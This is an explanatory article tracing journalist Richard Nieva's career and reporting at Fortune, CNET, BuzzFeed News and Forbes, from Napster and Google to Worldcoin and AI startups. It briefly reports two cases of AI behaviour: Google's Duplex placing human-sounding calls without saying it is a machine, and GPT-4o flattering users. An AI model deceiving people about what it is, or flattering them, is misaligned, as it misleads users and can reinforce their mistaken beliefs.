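# Richard Nieva: career of a technology reporter at CNET, BuzzFeed News and Forbes

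## How did Richard Nieva start in journalism, and what did he cover at CNET?

Richard Nieva is an American technology journalist who has written about Silicon Valley since the early 2010s. On the social network Bluesky, Nieva (2026) introduces himself as a senior writer at Forbes covering AI, formerly of BuzzFeed News, and as an "East Bay native", the East Bay being the Oakland and Berkeley side of San Francisco Bay. His employers, in order:

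- Fortune, the business magazine: bylines from December 2011 to August 2012, and one more in September 2013
- PandoDaily, a news site about startups: some time before CNET, exact dates undocumented
- CNET, a technology news and reviews site: from May 2014 at the latest until at least July 2020
- BuzzFeed News, the news arm of BuzzFeed: between CNET and Forbes
- Forbes, the business magazine: since 2022

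The memo announcing his hiring at Forbes confirms his earlier employers. Most of the dates before Forbes come from bylines on his articles, because his biographies give no dates. His biographies at Worth, CNET and Bluesky don't mention a school or degree.

### Early work at Fortune and PandoDaily

Fortune's author page, *Richard Nieva*, lists fourteen articles dated between 28 December 2011 and 27 August 2012. Several are about startups, including the networking company Nicira and the digital-book company Inkling. Two, "Personal tech gets down to business" and "The bane of IT departments: You", are about technology in the workplace. Nieva wrote "The great Silicon Valley IPO debate" with Matt Vella, published on 9 April 2012, a few weeks before Facebook sold shares to the public. Others cover a tax plan of Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner's, a basketball team and six facts about cash. Nieva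 did not yet have a beat (a company or subject that a reporter follows continuously).

His last Fortune piece, *Ashes to ashes, peer to peer* (2013), is much more ambitious. Nieva interviewed people who had built Napster, the 1999 music-sharing service, and people who had sued it, then edited their answers into a single story with only short linking passages of his own. Napster's software let users send files directly between their computers, and the service had 70 million users at its peak. The interviewees include Jordan Ritter, Napster's founding architect, and Eileen Richardson, its early chief executive, as well as two of their opponents from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), its chair, Hilary Rosen, and its lead attorney, Russell Frackman.

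Richardson admitted to Nieva that the possibility of illegality was "the first thing I thought" on seeing the software. Eddie Kessler, the head of engineering, recalled John Fanning, the uncle of Napster's creator Shawn Fanning, saying that a constitutional lawyer's report had found the company's position defensible. Jay Samit, then at the record company EMI, remembered Shawn Fanning and his co-founder Sean Parker arriving with no plan for paying anyone. He asked them to come back with one, and they never did. Richardson also described a heated phone call in which she asked Rosen which copyrights Napster was infringing, and Rosen told her to open Billboard magazine and read the top 200. The RIAA sued Napster on 6 December 1999.

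Fanning and Parker, however, did not respond to repeated interview requests, and Fanning's uncle, John Fanning, declined to comment. Ritter is therefore the only source for one of the more damaging episodes, a car ride in which the two founders talked about reincorporating the company to get rid of John Fanning, and he took back the word "plotting" almost as soon as he had used it. Nieva warned readers at the outset that memories may be fallible and that some of these accounts contradict each other, and he left the contradictions in.

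Nieva's time at PandoDaily is harder to date because his CNET biography lists the site, alongside Fortune, as a previous employer without giving dates. Sarah Lacy, a former TechCrunch writer, founded PandoDaily in 2012 to cover startups and their investors. Nieva could have worked there during the long gap in his Fortune bylines after August 2012, or in the months between the Napster piece and CNET, but that is inference.

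His work had also appeared in The New York Times, on CNNMoney.com and on CJR.org, the Columbia Journalism Review's website, according to *Richard Nieva*, a contributor biography at the business magazine Worth. The CNNMoney credit may overlap with his Fortune job, since CNNMoney hosted Fortune's website in those years.

### Reporter at CNET

CNET began in the 1990s and built its audience on technology news and product reviews. CBS owned it from 2008 to 2020. In AdForum's *Connie Guglielmo*, the editor in chief of CNET News describes overseeing a global team that produces breaking stories, analyses and features. Nieva wrote stories of all three kinds at CNET.

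The Benton Institute, a nonprofit that digests communications news, summarizes two of his early stories on its page *Richard Nieva*. One covers the California Senate's approval of a "kill switch" bill, which would require phone makers to install software, switched on at purchase, that lets owners lock a stolen phone and make it useless. Thompson (2014) reported in an Associated Press article, *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances*, that the Senate passed the bill 26 to 8 on 8 May 2014, so Nieva must have joined CNET by then.

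The Senate had rejected the bill two weeks earlier. Amendments removed tablets from the bill and won over Apple and Microsoft. Both companies declined to comment for Nieva's story, *California Senate approves smartphone kill switch bill*, according to a copy at techitcom. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, praised the vote, while the wireless industry's trade group, the CTIA, remained opposed. Some senators also worried that the penalties would fall on shops selling the phones.

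The other summary is of an interview with Adam Cahan, who ran Yahoo's mobile division. Cahan told Nieva that when Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, proposed a separate mobile group, he doubted the idea because he thought everybody at the company should be working on mobile if it was going to be big. Almost 40 acquisitions later, he had changed his mind. The unit dated from October 2012 and Mayer had approached him "almost two years ago", so the interview dates from about the middle of 2014.

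These two stories match the two descriptions of his beat. Worth called him a senior reporter covering "everything from Google and Facebook to smartphone theft". His CNET biography describes him as a senior reporter focusing on Google and Yahoo. Neither description is dated or shows whether CNET hired him at that rank or promoted him to it. Yahoo faded as a subject once Verizon bought its internet business in 2017, but Google remained one.

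Nieva's longest piece of on-the-ground reporting from these years was a profile of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. CNET published it in April 2018, the same month Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. MediaPost's *Looking Into Zuckerberg's Past* (2018) lists the profile under 22 April. Zuckerberg declined an interview, so Nieva went to Dobbs Ferry, the New York suburb where Zuckerberg grew up, and to Williston, North Dakota, an oil town Zuckerberg had visited on a national tour the previous summer.

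The profile, available in full as MacSurfer's *Citizen Zuck*, opens with a story that may not be true. A barber in Dobbs Ferry told Nieva that Zuckerberg had dropped in a few years earlier and admitted that Facebook had become too big to control easily. Three days after his representatives heard the story, Zuckerberg replied that he did not know the barber and had never been in the shop. The barber stuck to his account. Nieva printed both versions without choosing between them, much as he had done with the Napster veterans.

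Nieva's reporting on Zuckerberg's visit to Williston produced firmer findings. Zuckerberg travelled with an "advance" team like a politician's, and his aides at first told the mayor's office only that an executive from a Fortune 100 company was coming. They also said public officials could not take part. Afterwards Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that the town had ten men for every woman, but Shawn Wenko, the town's director of economic development, put the ratio at about five to four. Wenko and the other organisers spoke by name, while the oil workers, some of whom called the visit a publicity stunt, spoke anonymously because many of their employers forbade them to talk to the press. The workers' remarks give a sense of the mood on the rigs, but a few men in a hotel lobby are not a representative sample of the town.

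Two weeks later CNET ran an exclusive on Duplex, Google's system for making phone calls in a synthetic voice that passes for human. CBS News, then a sister outlet, reprinted it without a byline as *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*. A few days before its annual developer conference, Google invited the CNET reporter to its campus in Mountain View and played a 51-second recording of someone booking a table for two. One of the voices was Google Assistant, the company's digital helper, which said "um" and "mm hmm" and paused before answering.

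The article explains how the feature would work. A user asks the Assistant for a haircut at noon on Sunday, and the Assistant asks for a fallback time. If the salon takes online bookings, the software books online. Otherwise, it phones the salon and then texts the user a confirmation. When a call goes wrong, a human operator takes over and has to start the conversation from scratch. Google planned to begin that summer by letting a small number of users book restaurant tables, make hair appointments and check holiday opening hours.

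All of this came from Google. Nick Fox, who ran product and design for the Assistant, and Yossi Matias, a vice president of engineering, gave interviews, but the company refused a live demonstration, and the article says readers have to take Google's word for it. Stanford futurist Paul Saffo argued that anyone who builds such a realistic machine has an obligation to disclose what it is. Disclosure turned out to be the contentious issue. Matias had said that the software would "likely" identify itself to the person answering, although it had not done so in the recordings.

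Within a day, other outlets were relying on Matias's hedged statement to CNET about disclosure. WGLT (2018), a public radio station, quoted critics who called the calls deception, and the entrepreneur Anil Dash, who thought Duplex failed the test of informed consent by design. Google had promised transparency only in general terms in its blog post, so the station cited what Matias had told CNET. The NZ Herald carried a report whose writers had asked Google whether Duplex would announce that it was not human. They got no answer, so the report also relied on the CNET interview. CNET's article, which began as a privileged preview of the product, thus supplied the most specific statement either outlet had about disclosure.

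### Google in 2020: Schmidt's exit and the antitrust hearing

Nieva's best-known scoop at CNET, published on 9 May 2020, was the news that Eric Schmidt no longer worked for Google. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He later became a technical adviser to Google and its parent company, Alphabet, a job that the company never clearly described. Nieva reported that Schmidt had left that job in February without a public announcement, ending his 19 years at the company.

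*Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*, the CBS News reprint of Nieva's article, relies on a single unnamed source, "a person familiar with the situation", for Schmidt's February departure. The same person said that Schmidt had still had two administrative assistants at Google's headquarters, whom the company had since reassigned. Representatives for Schmidt and for Google declined to comment, and Nieva gave no reason for the departure.

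Other outlets quickly picked up CNET's report. 9to5Google's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt quietly left Alphabet in February after 19-year career* (2020) came out the same day, crediting CNET and adding background on the adviser's role, which Schmidt had taken up in January 2018. SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt bows out of Google after 19 years* (2020) followed on the Sunday and noted that the source was unnamed. A wire story in Business Standard, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt leaves Alphabet board after 18 years*, also credited CNET but mistook the adviser's post he had left for a seat on the board. 9to5Google added no second source for the central claim, and the number of headlines is better evidence of the report's reach than of its accuracy.

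Thurrott's *Schmidt Has Reportedly Left Alphabet*, a post on a site about Microsoft and personal technology, did criticize the report. It said that CNET "isn't known for breaking news like this", that the article had at first cited a single source, and that even this mention had since disappeared. But the attribution appears twice in the CBS News copy, and SiliconANGLE referred to it a day after publication. CNET may have edited the sentence and restored it, or CBS may have copied an early version. In either case, the criticism that the article cited only one source still applies.

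The news mattered because Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology, including machine learning, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress on AI for defence. Critics feared that he could use both positions to favour Google. In the same week, Governor Andrew Cuomo had appointed him to lead a commission to modernise New York State's technology after the pandemic, which raised similar worries. Holding those posts while on Google's staff was an obvious conflict of interest, so the public had reason to know when he left the company.

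Schmidt's salary as an adviser was one dollar a year, and he kept his shares in the company, worth about $5.3 billion, after leaving. Nieva's article includes both figures and describes Schmidt's exit from the payroll as symbolic.

He also described other departures from the company's leadership. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in late 2019, and the legal chief, David Drummond, had retired in January after scrutiny of past relationships. Meanwhile, employees had spent three years at odds with management over sexual misconduct allegations against executives, a censored search engine for China and AI work for the Defense Department. The article also recalls that Google blacklisted CNET's reporters in 2005 because a story on the user data Google had amassed included personal details about Schmidt, all found through Google searches.

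That summer Nieva covered the other major pressure on Google, antitrust scrutiny. On 29 July 2020 the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified by video to a House antitrust subcommittee. In *Congress zeroes in on Google during historic tech antitrust hearing*, Nieva (2020) judged that Google faced more criticism than the other three companies. David Cicilline, the Democrat leading the investigation, opened by asking Pichai why Google "steals content from honest businesses", referring to the answers Google now shows in search results that once contained only links. Pichai disagreed with that description. Republicans pressed him on China and on bias against conservatives, and he answered that YouTube had more conservative voices than ever.

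Nieva reported this the same day from public testimony, so readers can check it in a way they can't check the Schmidt story. To show why the questions mattered, he reported that Google handled around 90% of online searches in the United States and made almost all of its $160 billion in annual sales from advertising. It owned every side of the online advertising auction, and its Android software ran almost nine in ten of the smartphones shipped worldwide. He also reported that Google faced the most imminent antitrust action of the four companies, with a Justice Department lawsuit expected that summer. The department sued in October.

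Nieva's CNET biography now says he "was a senior reporter" but doesn't give the date he left. He went from CNET to BuzzFeed News.

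## What did he report at BuzzFeed News, and how did he come to Forbes?

Nieva joined BuzzFeed News between the end of July 2020, when he was still writing for CNET, and April 2022, when his investigation of the cryptocurrency company Worldcoin came out. His exact starting date and title there are undocumented. His editors were John Paczkowski, who ran technology and business coverage, and Paczkowski's deputy, Katharine Schwab, formerly of the business magazine Fast Company. Paczkowski had been at BuzzFeed since February 2015, and his desk won a Polk award and a Pulitzer Prize in 2021, according to Roush (2022), in *Forbes hires Paczkowski from BuzzFeed News*.

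When Forbes hired Nieva, it described him as a "beat reporter" but did not name the beat. His beat at CNET had been Google, a public company with a headquarters he could visit. Worldcoin, which he covered at BuzzFeed News, had no product on the market and did much of its work in Africa and Asia.

### The Worldcoin investigation

*Inside Worldcoin's Globe-Spanning, Eyeball-Scanning, Free Crypto Giveaway* appeared on 5 April 2022. Nieva shared the byline with Aman Sethi, as Hendrix (2022) notes in *Worldcoin*, his introduction to a podcast for which he interviewed them both. Sethi had been editor in chief of HuffPost India before BuzzFeed News hired him as a technology reporter, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. Nothing in the article indicates who did which part of the reporting.

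Worldcoin's founders, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, proposed to give a new digital currency to all 7.9 billion people on Earth. They described the eventual goal as a universal basic income. To stop people from claiming twice, Worldcoin used the Orb, a silver sphere that photographs irises. Software would turn each pair of irises into a unique string of letters and numbers, an "iris-hash", so that the company could recognise anyone who had already signed up.

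People received a voucher for $20 worth of Worldcoin in return for a scan. The currency had not launched, so the voucher was worth nothing. Late in 2021 the company switched to offering 25 tokens, which had no dollar value. The BuzzFeed News story opens with Kudzanayi, a 32-year-old truck driver who stopped at a Worldcoin stand in a shopping mall because he needed the money. One of the men there boasted that the voucher would rise in value by 500%. When the reporters texted Kudzanayi months later, he mistook them for Worldcoin staff and called them thieves.

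Nieva and Sethi worked from confidential company presentations, contracts, marketing materials and more than 100 screenshots of discussions between Worldcoin executives and the "Orb operators" who did the scanning. They also interviewed eight current and former operators in Africa, Asia and Europe, who spoke anonymously because they feared retribution from the company and local authorities. Eight is a fair number, since Worldcoin had only 30 Orbs in the field in December 2021, but people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. The screenshots are stronger evidence because the people in them weren't writing for publication. Alex Blania, Worldcoin's chief executive, gave an interview, and the company answered many of the charges in writing.

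### How Worldcoin recruited and paid its operators

Applicants recorded a video introduction and wrote a pitch for how they would run a sign-up business. Worldcoin gave those it accepted one Orb to start and a target of about 500 sign-ups a week, and encouraged them to hire sub-operators. Operators had to return the Orb if they fell below 500 sign-ups for two weeks in a row, and could get another if they passed 700 for two weeks in a row.

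Operators earned $3 per sign-up in tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and $6 for each sign-up beyond the target. An operator who just met the target took in about $1,500 a week and paid for sub-operators' wages and any promotion out of that. Some hired DJs, and one asked passers-by whether they thought the Orb was a disco ball.

In March 2022 Worldcoin changed the terms in certain markets so that users could claim only 2.5 tokens a week for ten weeks, instead of the full voucher at once. Operators earned $5.30 for each user who claimed at least three times and $0.60 for each user who didn't. Excluding bonuses, an operator now needed slightly more than half of all users to make three claims to match the old $3. That was a lot to expect of people already angry about a voucher they couldn't spend. Operators said their earnings had fallen, and some announced a strike of several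 days from 1 April. Worldcoin replied that it was experimenting with different incentives during field testing and that pay might change again, "perhaps significantly".

### The charges and the company's replies

Users who had waited months for their money blamed the operators. One operator's team received hundreds of angry texts, and some sub-operators disconnected their SIM cards to escape them. Worldcoin said it had taken "immediate action" in that case. But it had postponed the launch again in January, and its contract with operators did not guarantee that it would ever issue the tokens. Blania accepted that communication and marketing "could have been clearer and better" in some places and said the company would improve them.

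The Orbs often failed. One operator texted colleagues that 60% of sign-ups on one device had failed. Another had quit a job to become an operator, waited five months for an Orb and received one that overheated in the sun. After the operator sent it for repair, Worldcoin gave it to someone else because of missed targets. The company called the 60% failure rate an "isolated outlier" and declined to comment on the reassigned Orb.

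It also called late bonus payments an "isolated outlier", although it had earlier told operators on the chat service Discord that technical problems were delaying them. Blania told the reporters that heat and reflections in Kenya had affected the Orb in ways the team had never seen in its German office. An account excerpted at OODA Loop describes an earlier failure, in August 2021, when an Orb could not record the iris of a top executive at Tools For Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, despite several attempts.

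Duplicate sign-ups were a more serious problem, because the Orb was meant to prevent them. Two operators told Nieva and Sethi that they could sign up the same person more than once, and one had spent a night repeatedly scanning about 20 friends to raise the numbers. Blania conceded that repeat sign-ups had "definitely" happened and said some early prototypes did not work properly. Worldcoin had by then collected almost half a million iris scans, but because of the repeat sign-ups, the number of people scanned may have been lower.

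Three operators also said police in Zimbabwe, where banks may not process cryptocurrency transactions, had detained at least two of their colleagues at work. Blania confirmed that operators had been detained, in "less than five" incidents in total. Worldcoin then drafted a standard letter for operators to show the authorities. The company said it always checked the law before entering a country. Nieva and Sethi cited a Bloomberg report that Worldcoin had since stopped operating in several countries, including Zimbabwe, France and Ghana.

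### What Worldcoin wanted the scans for

Nieva and Sethi argued that the Orb mattered more to Worldcoin's business than the giveaway. In one confidential presentation, the company described its technology as "a new kind of CAPTCHA for Web3" (Web3 is a catch-all name for services built on blockchains). The underlying problem is how to show that an online account belongs to a real, unique person without revealing who that person is, which researchers call proof of personhood. In its contract, Worldcoin told operators to think of themselves as product testers, and its consent form allowed it to use the data to train a neural network to recognise irises.

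Blania called the suggestion that Worldcoin existed to harvest eye scans "just very wrong". He said the company had not wanted to build a biometric device but had found no other way to give everyone a fair share. He expected the company to make money mainly from a rise in the token's price as more people held it, though he did not rule out charging for authentication. Blania may well be sincere about the company's motives, but users had still handed over their biometric data for a token that might never exist.

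Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked whether Worldcoin was a currency company or a data broker, and said that paying people for their biometrics was a problem either way. Worldcoin answered that it was "not a data company" and did not sell or exploit personal data. But its consent form allowed it to share users' data with third parties, who could use it as they saw fit. The company promised to delete the iris images once it had perfected its algorithms, but gave no date. Users could withdraw consent, but Nieva and Sethi found it unclear how Worldcoin would find and erase one person's data after anonymizing it all.

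Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who wrote an early paper on proof of personhood in 2008, thought that proving personhood while preserving privacy would be a significant advance. But he considered Worldcoin's central database a massive invasion of privacy and warned that hackers could compromise it through the Orbs. Blania agreed that no hardware had ever proved uncrackable and said the company was building ways to detect compromised devices. Worldcoin replied that, by Ford's reasoning, Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, would also be an invasion of privacy, but Indian privacy advocates have said for years that it is.

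Worldcoin's terms, privacy policy and consent form were in English. Elias Okwara of the advocacy group Access Now pointed out that most Kenyans speak Kiswahili and doubted they could give informed consent to documents they could not read. The company said it would soon publish its privacy form in six languages and that, in the meantime, operators explained everything in the local language.

Worldcoin paid those operators for each scan, which weakens this answer. One operator recalled being advised by a company representative to "just tell people it's free money". Worldcoin's written guidelines forbade operators to call the currency a "great investment", so the advice may not have been policy. But a former operator, who still felt guilty, described the job as telling people "what they want to hear, not the truth".

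Worldcoin's clearest legal risk was in Kenya. Nieva and Sethi first write that a new Kenyan law forbids the export of biometric data, then specify later in the article that it forbids export without the data protection commissioner's approval. Worldcoin processed data in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told BuzzFeed News that her office "was not aware" that the company was collecting Kenyans' biometric data and sending it abroad, so she almost certainly had not approved it. Worldcoin still had until 14 July to register and submit an impact assessment, and Nieva and Sethi write only that its practices "could" break the law. The company said that it would soon contact the commission and had already carried out its own "rigorous" assessment.

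The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both Worldcoin and BuzzFeed, a conflict of interest that the article discloses near the top. The firm declined to comment. It is hard to see any sign in the story that the newsroom went easy on Worldcoin because of the connection.

### After publication

MIT Technology Review published its own investigation on 6 April, a day after BuzzFeed News. Its reporters, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi, had worked separately from Nieva and Sethi. Their headline also accused Worldcoin of deception and of exploiting workers. Hendrix thought the two reports could together serve as a case study in "what not to do" when testing technology on poorer communities. The second investigation supports the BuzzFeed News findings better than the quick rewrites that followed. One of these, Futurism's *Startup That Exchanges Crypto for Eyeball Scans Descends Into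 Chaos*, added no reporting and said that the Orb scanned retinas.

Worldcoin launched its token in 2023, and crowds in Nairobi signed up. Jackson Maina, an unemployed graduate, told Quartz that he had bills to pay and "we can talk about privacy later". His remark suggests that translating the forms would have solved only part of the consent problem, because people who need money quickly may agree to a scan whatever the form says.

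Kenya's government suspended Worldcoin's activities that year, according to a Reuters report listed by the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained. The IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, reported that regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, South Korea and Spain have also investigated the project, now called World Network, and that it has faced fines and demands to delete data in some places. Altman called such reactions understandable for such a new technology.

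### From BuzzFeed News to Forbes

BuzzFeed News was already shrinking when the Worldcoin story came out. Two weeks earlier, on 22 March 2022, its top editors had left and the company had offered buyouts to reporters covering investigations, politics, inequality and science, according to *BuzzFeed News' top editors leave as the company offers buyouts* (Tameez, 2022). The offer did not include technology reporters, but their desk soon lost much of its staff.

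Forbes announced in May that it had hired Paczkowski to run its technology coverage from 11 July. On 22 June its chief content officer, Randall Lane, told staff that four of Paczkowski's BuzzFeed colleagues would join him "in the coming weeks", in a memo printed in *Forbes hires four BuzzFeed tech news staffers* (Roush, 2022). Schwab would be a senior editor, and Nieva, Emily Baker-White and Sarah Emerson would be writers. Baker-White, a lawyer who had worked at Facebook and Spotify, had just reported on recordings of 80 internal TikTok meetings about access from China to American users' data. Emerson, whose subjects included cryptocurrency, had joined BuzzFeed News only in December (Roush, 2021, *BuzzFeed News hires Emerson as a senior tech reporter*).

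Lane called Nieva a "standout beat reporter" who pursued both long investigations and quick scoops, and who was "known and feared (respectfully) among the Silicon Valley giants". The praise came from a new employer's memo celebrating its own hires, and Lane was as warm about the other three. He cited only one piece of Nieva's work, the CNET scoop about Eric Schmidt leaving Google, and did not mention the Worldcoin investigation, which was then less than three months old.

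Lane presented the hires as a team following its editor, and that is probably the main reason Nieva moved. The buyouts may have made leaving easier. Joseph Bernstein, a senior technology reporter who had been at BuzzFeed since 2013, took one within a week of the memo (Roush, 2022, *BuzzFeed senior tech reporter Bernstein taking buyout*). BuzzFeed shut its news division in the spring of 2023, several months after Nieva joined Forbes.

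## What has he covered at Forbes?

Nieva started at Forbes as a writer and had become a senior writer by February 2026. The date of the promotion is undocumented.

Between August 2025 and April 2026, Nieva posted 20 Forbes stories and lists on Bluesky. Only one is mainly about Google, his old beat. It describes Google's partnership with Mill, a company that makes a smart trash bin. Mill will train its AI on food waste from Google's campus. Most of the others are about companies that build AI, sell it, or supply the chips, data and software behind it.

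### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Nieva arrived at Forbes. Google's management treated it as an emergency. The founders, Page and Brin, came back for several meetings about AI strategy and approved plans to put more chatbot features into the search engine.

In February 2023 Forbes reported that Brin, besides attending meetings, had asked for access to the data used to train LaMDA, the language model behind Google's new chatbot, Bard. Business Insider's *Sergey Brin appears to make first request in years to access Google* (2023) summarizes the report. Screenshots seen by Forbes showed that he made the request on 24 January. It appeared to be his first such request in years, and a small technical change followed. Some employees were displeased. One commented "Fix Google First", perhaps because Google had just decided to lay off 6% of its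 workforce, and another wrote "At least talk to us".

Business Insider credits Forbes without naming a reporter, so Nieva's authorship is unconfirmed. One access request was slight evidence that Brin had gone back to engineering, but later that year he was working regularly on Google's Gemini models.

### Mercor and the people who train AI

Nieva wrote twice in the autumn of 2025 about Mercor, an AI training-data company. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and others to write, grade or correct the material AI models learn from. A lawyer might write a task from legal practice, list what a good answer must contain, and grade a model's attempts against the list. The AI developer uses the grades to train the model further.

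The first story, on 3 September, profiled Mercor at a lucky moment. In June Meta had bought almost half of Scale AI, Mercor's largest competitor, and hired its chief executive. Other AI developers now had reason to take their work elsewhere, since Scale had close ties to one of their rivals. One of Mercor's founders told Nieva that startups rarely have a moment when "your biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight".

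Eight weeks later Mercor raised money at a valuation of $10 billion. Nieva reported that this made its founders, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, the world's youngest self-made billionaires at 22. Mark Zuckerberg had been 23 when he became a billionaire. The Mercor founders' fortunes existed mostly on paper, because such estimates multiply a founder's stake by the company's valuation in the latest funding round.

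Foody, the chief executive, predicted in a separate interview with Fortune (2025) that AI would automate "maybe two-thirds of knowledge work" and that this would free people to cure cancer and go to Mars. He compared the change to an industrial revolution and thought it easy to fall into a "Luddite mindset". He has an interest in the forecast, since Mercor earns its money from developers who are trying to make it come true. Fortune described the company's growth as a flywheel, in which each new client brings in more evaluators and each evaluator improves the models. But this growth depends on tasks that experts can still do better than the models, and every round of training makes those harder to find.

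In January 2026 Mercor published the first results from APEX-Agents, its own test of how well leading AI models perform business tasks. In late March attackers reportedly got into the company through LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models. They may have exposed up to four terabytes of data, including contractors' personal information. Contractors then filed several class actions, and Meta and other large clients paused their work with Mercor.

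### Agents, coding tools and chips

Nieva next profiled Sierra, a startup with much better-known founders, Bret Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI's board, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Sierra was worth $10 billion when his story appeared on 5 November 2025. It sells AI agents for customer service, which is software that answers a company's customers and can carry out some of their requests. The founders want agents to become the main way that businesses deal with customers.

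For the profile, Nieva talked to two of Taylor and Bavor's former bosses, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Zuckerberg had refused to be interviewed in 2018 for Nieva's story about him, but talking about a former colleague is a much easier request to grant. Former bosses can explain why investors trust Taylor and Bavor, but they are less help in judging whether Sierra's agents solve customers' problems.

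Nieva also covered the market for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. On 14 November he, Iain Martin and Rashi Shrivastava broke the news that Lovable, a Swedish vibe-coding company, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $6 billion. Lovable announced a funding round at a $6.6 billion valuation the next month.

In March 2026 he reported that Replit, an American competitor run by Amjad Masad, had raised $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion and was releasing a new coding agent, which it wanted to feel more like doodling on a whiteboard. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, told Forbes that the product would "redefine" vibe coding. Nieva noted that Graham was an early investor in Replit.

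A week later, Nieva wrote about Vercel, a web-hosting company. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $340 million by the end of February, and a funding round the previous September had made its founder, Guillermo Rauch, a billionaire. Nieva wrote a similar story about Grafana Labs, whose software helps companies monitor their data and internal systems. It had reached $400 million in annual recurring revenue and had arranged for shareholders to sell up to $150 million of stock. Both stories are useful, but they depend heavily on figures that private companies choose to release.

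His interviews with executives at larger companies have the same limitation. Mike Krieger of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Nieva that business customers tend to stay, citing the fact that 60% of them used more than one Claude product. That figure measures how many customers use several products, which is not quite the same as how many stay. Nieva had earlier reported on Anthropic's first project in government social work, a partnership with the startup Binti to help social workers with paperwork.

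He also interviewed AMD's head of AI about the chipmaker's large supply deal with OpenAI. The executive said AMD's software had helped win the agreement. Software matters in this market because most AI developers have built their systems around tools from AMD's rival Nvidia, and a cheaper chip is little use if their programs run badly on it.

In April 2026 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told Nieva that the company was still "bullish" on the Middle East although drone strikes had damaged data centres there. Garman hoped that Amazon's deal with OpenAI would help it improve its Trainium chips. In September 2025 Nieva and Shrivastava asked European founders about President Trump's $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Some welcomed it because it would help them keep their engineers.

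### Choosing companies for the Forbes lists

In March 2026 Nieva announced that he was taking over Forbes's annual Next Billion-Dollar Startups list and invited companies worth less than $1 billion to apply. The list normally names the 25 startups that Forbes considers most likely to pass that value. In earlier editions Forbes compiled it with TrueBridge Capital Partners, an investment firm that asks venture capitalists to nominate companies. Venture capitalists know these companies well, but they benefit when one of their own investments makes the list. Forbes also approaches startups directly, collects their financial figures and interviews founders before choosing.

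The job gives Nieva a different kind of influence from reporting. A place on the list can help a young company attract customers, staff and investors, and many of the candidates are in the industry he covers. Forbes's lists and reporting also overlapped at Mercor, whose three founders were all on the 30 Under 30 list for 2025 before Nieva profiled the company.

Forbes's Cloud 100, produced with the investors Bessemer Venture Partners and Salesforce Ventures, ranks private companies that sell software and computing over the internet. The ranking is based on market leadership, estimated valuation, operating results, and people and culture, and chief executives of public cloud companies help judge the entrants. On the tenth list, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took the first two places, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, entered the top ten. Both of Forbes's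 partners had invested in Anthropic. Nieva promoted the list on Bluesky as "our" Cloud 100, but his part in compiling it is undocumented.

### Older people and GPT-4o users

Two stories from late 2025 are about people who use chatbots for company or support. For the first, published on 18 October, Nieva and Shrivastava interviewed elderly people who talk to AI bots in nursing homes and at home to relieve loneliness. One of them said the calls were not about anything important, "but it gives me something to do". That benefit is modest, and perhaps more believable than a cure for loneliness. Interviews can show what the calls mean to people, but not whether the bots reduce loneliness over time or replace visits from other people.

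The second, on 19 December, was about OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 less warm and agreeable in ChatGPT than the older GPT-4o, which sometimes flattered users. Nieva reported that a group of users found the change disruptive, particularly for people with autism, ADHD and special needs. OpenAI had a good reason for the change, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a user's delusions or bad decisions. But the complaint also deserves weight, because some users had built routines around a particular model that the company could alter without their consent. Users who organise to complain are not a random sample, so the story is better evidence that the harm occurred than of how common it was.

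### The Sam Altman profile

Nieva's most prominent story at Forbes is the magazine's cover profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which he wrote with Anna Tong. Altman gave two long interviews at OpenAI's offices, despite Nieva's earlier investigation of Worldcoin. The profile appeared online on 3 February 2026, and the next day Forbes published a second article with material that had not fitted into it, on subjects including Elon Musk, Trump, robotics, vaccines and fatherhood.

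Nieva listed five of the other people interviewed: Bob Iger of Disney, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Brian Chesky of Airbnb, and Graham. The list is impressive but not neutral. SoftBank and Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Disney had agreed in December to invest. Chesky is a friend of Altman's, and Graham had chosen Altman to run Y Combinator. Nieva singled out Graham's remark, "He's good at getting people to do what he wants," which can be read as praise or as a warning.

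Nieva later talked about the profile in a Forbes video with Giacomo Tognini, a deputy editor. According to an unsigned summary of the video, Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), he recalled that Altman had brought out a collection of historical objects in chronological order, from a 40,000-year-old hand axe to a Bronze Age sword and finally a chip that had trained an early version of ChatGPT. "It was kind of like he was at show and tell," Nieva said. Altman presumably knew that this order presented OpenAI as the latest step in the history of human tools.

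Altman called the common criticism that he takes on too much "well-deserved". OpenAI began as a side project while he was president of Y Combinator, and it took up so much of his time that his partners made him choose between the two. By early 2026 OpenAI was developing a video generator, a web browser, products for businesses and a hardware device, and had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres. Nieva said that "people are worried that they're doing too much". OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic among business customers, and Altman had declared a "code red" over the quality of Google's Gemini 3, three years after ChatGPT had caused one at Google.

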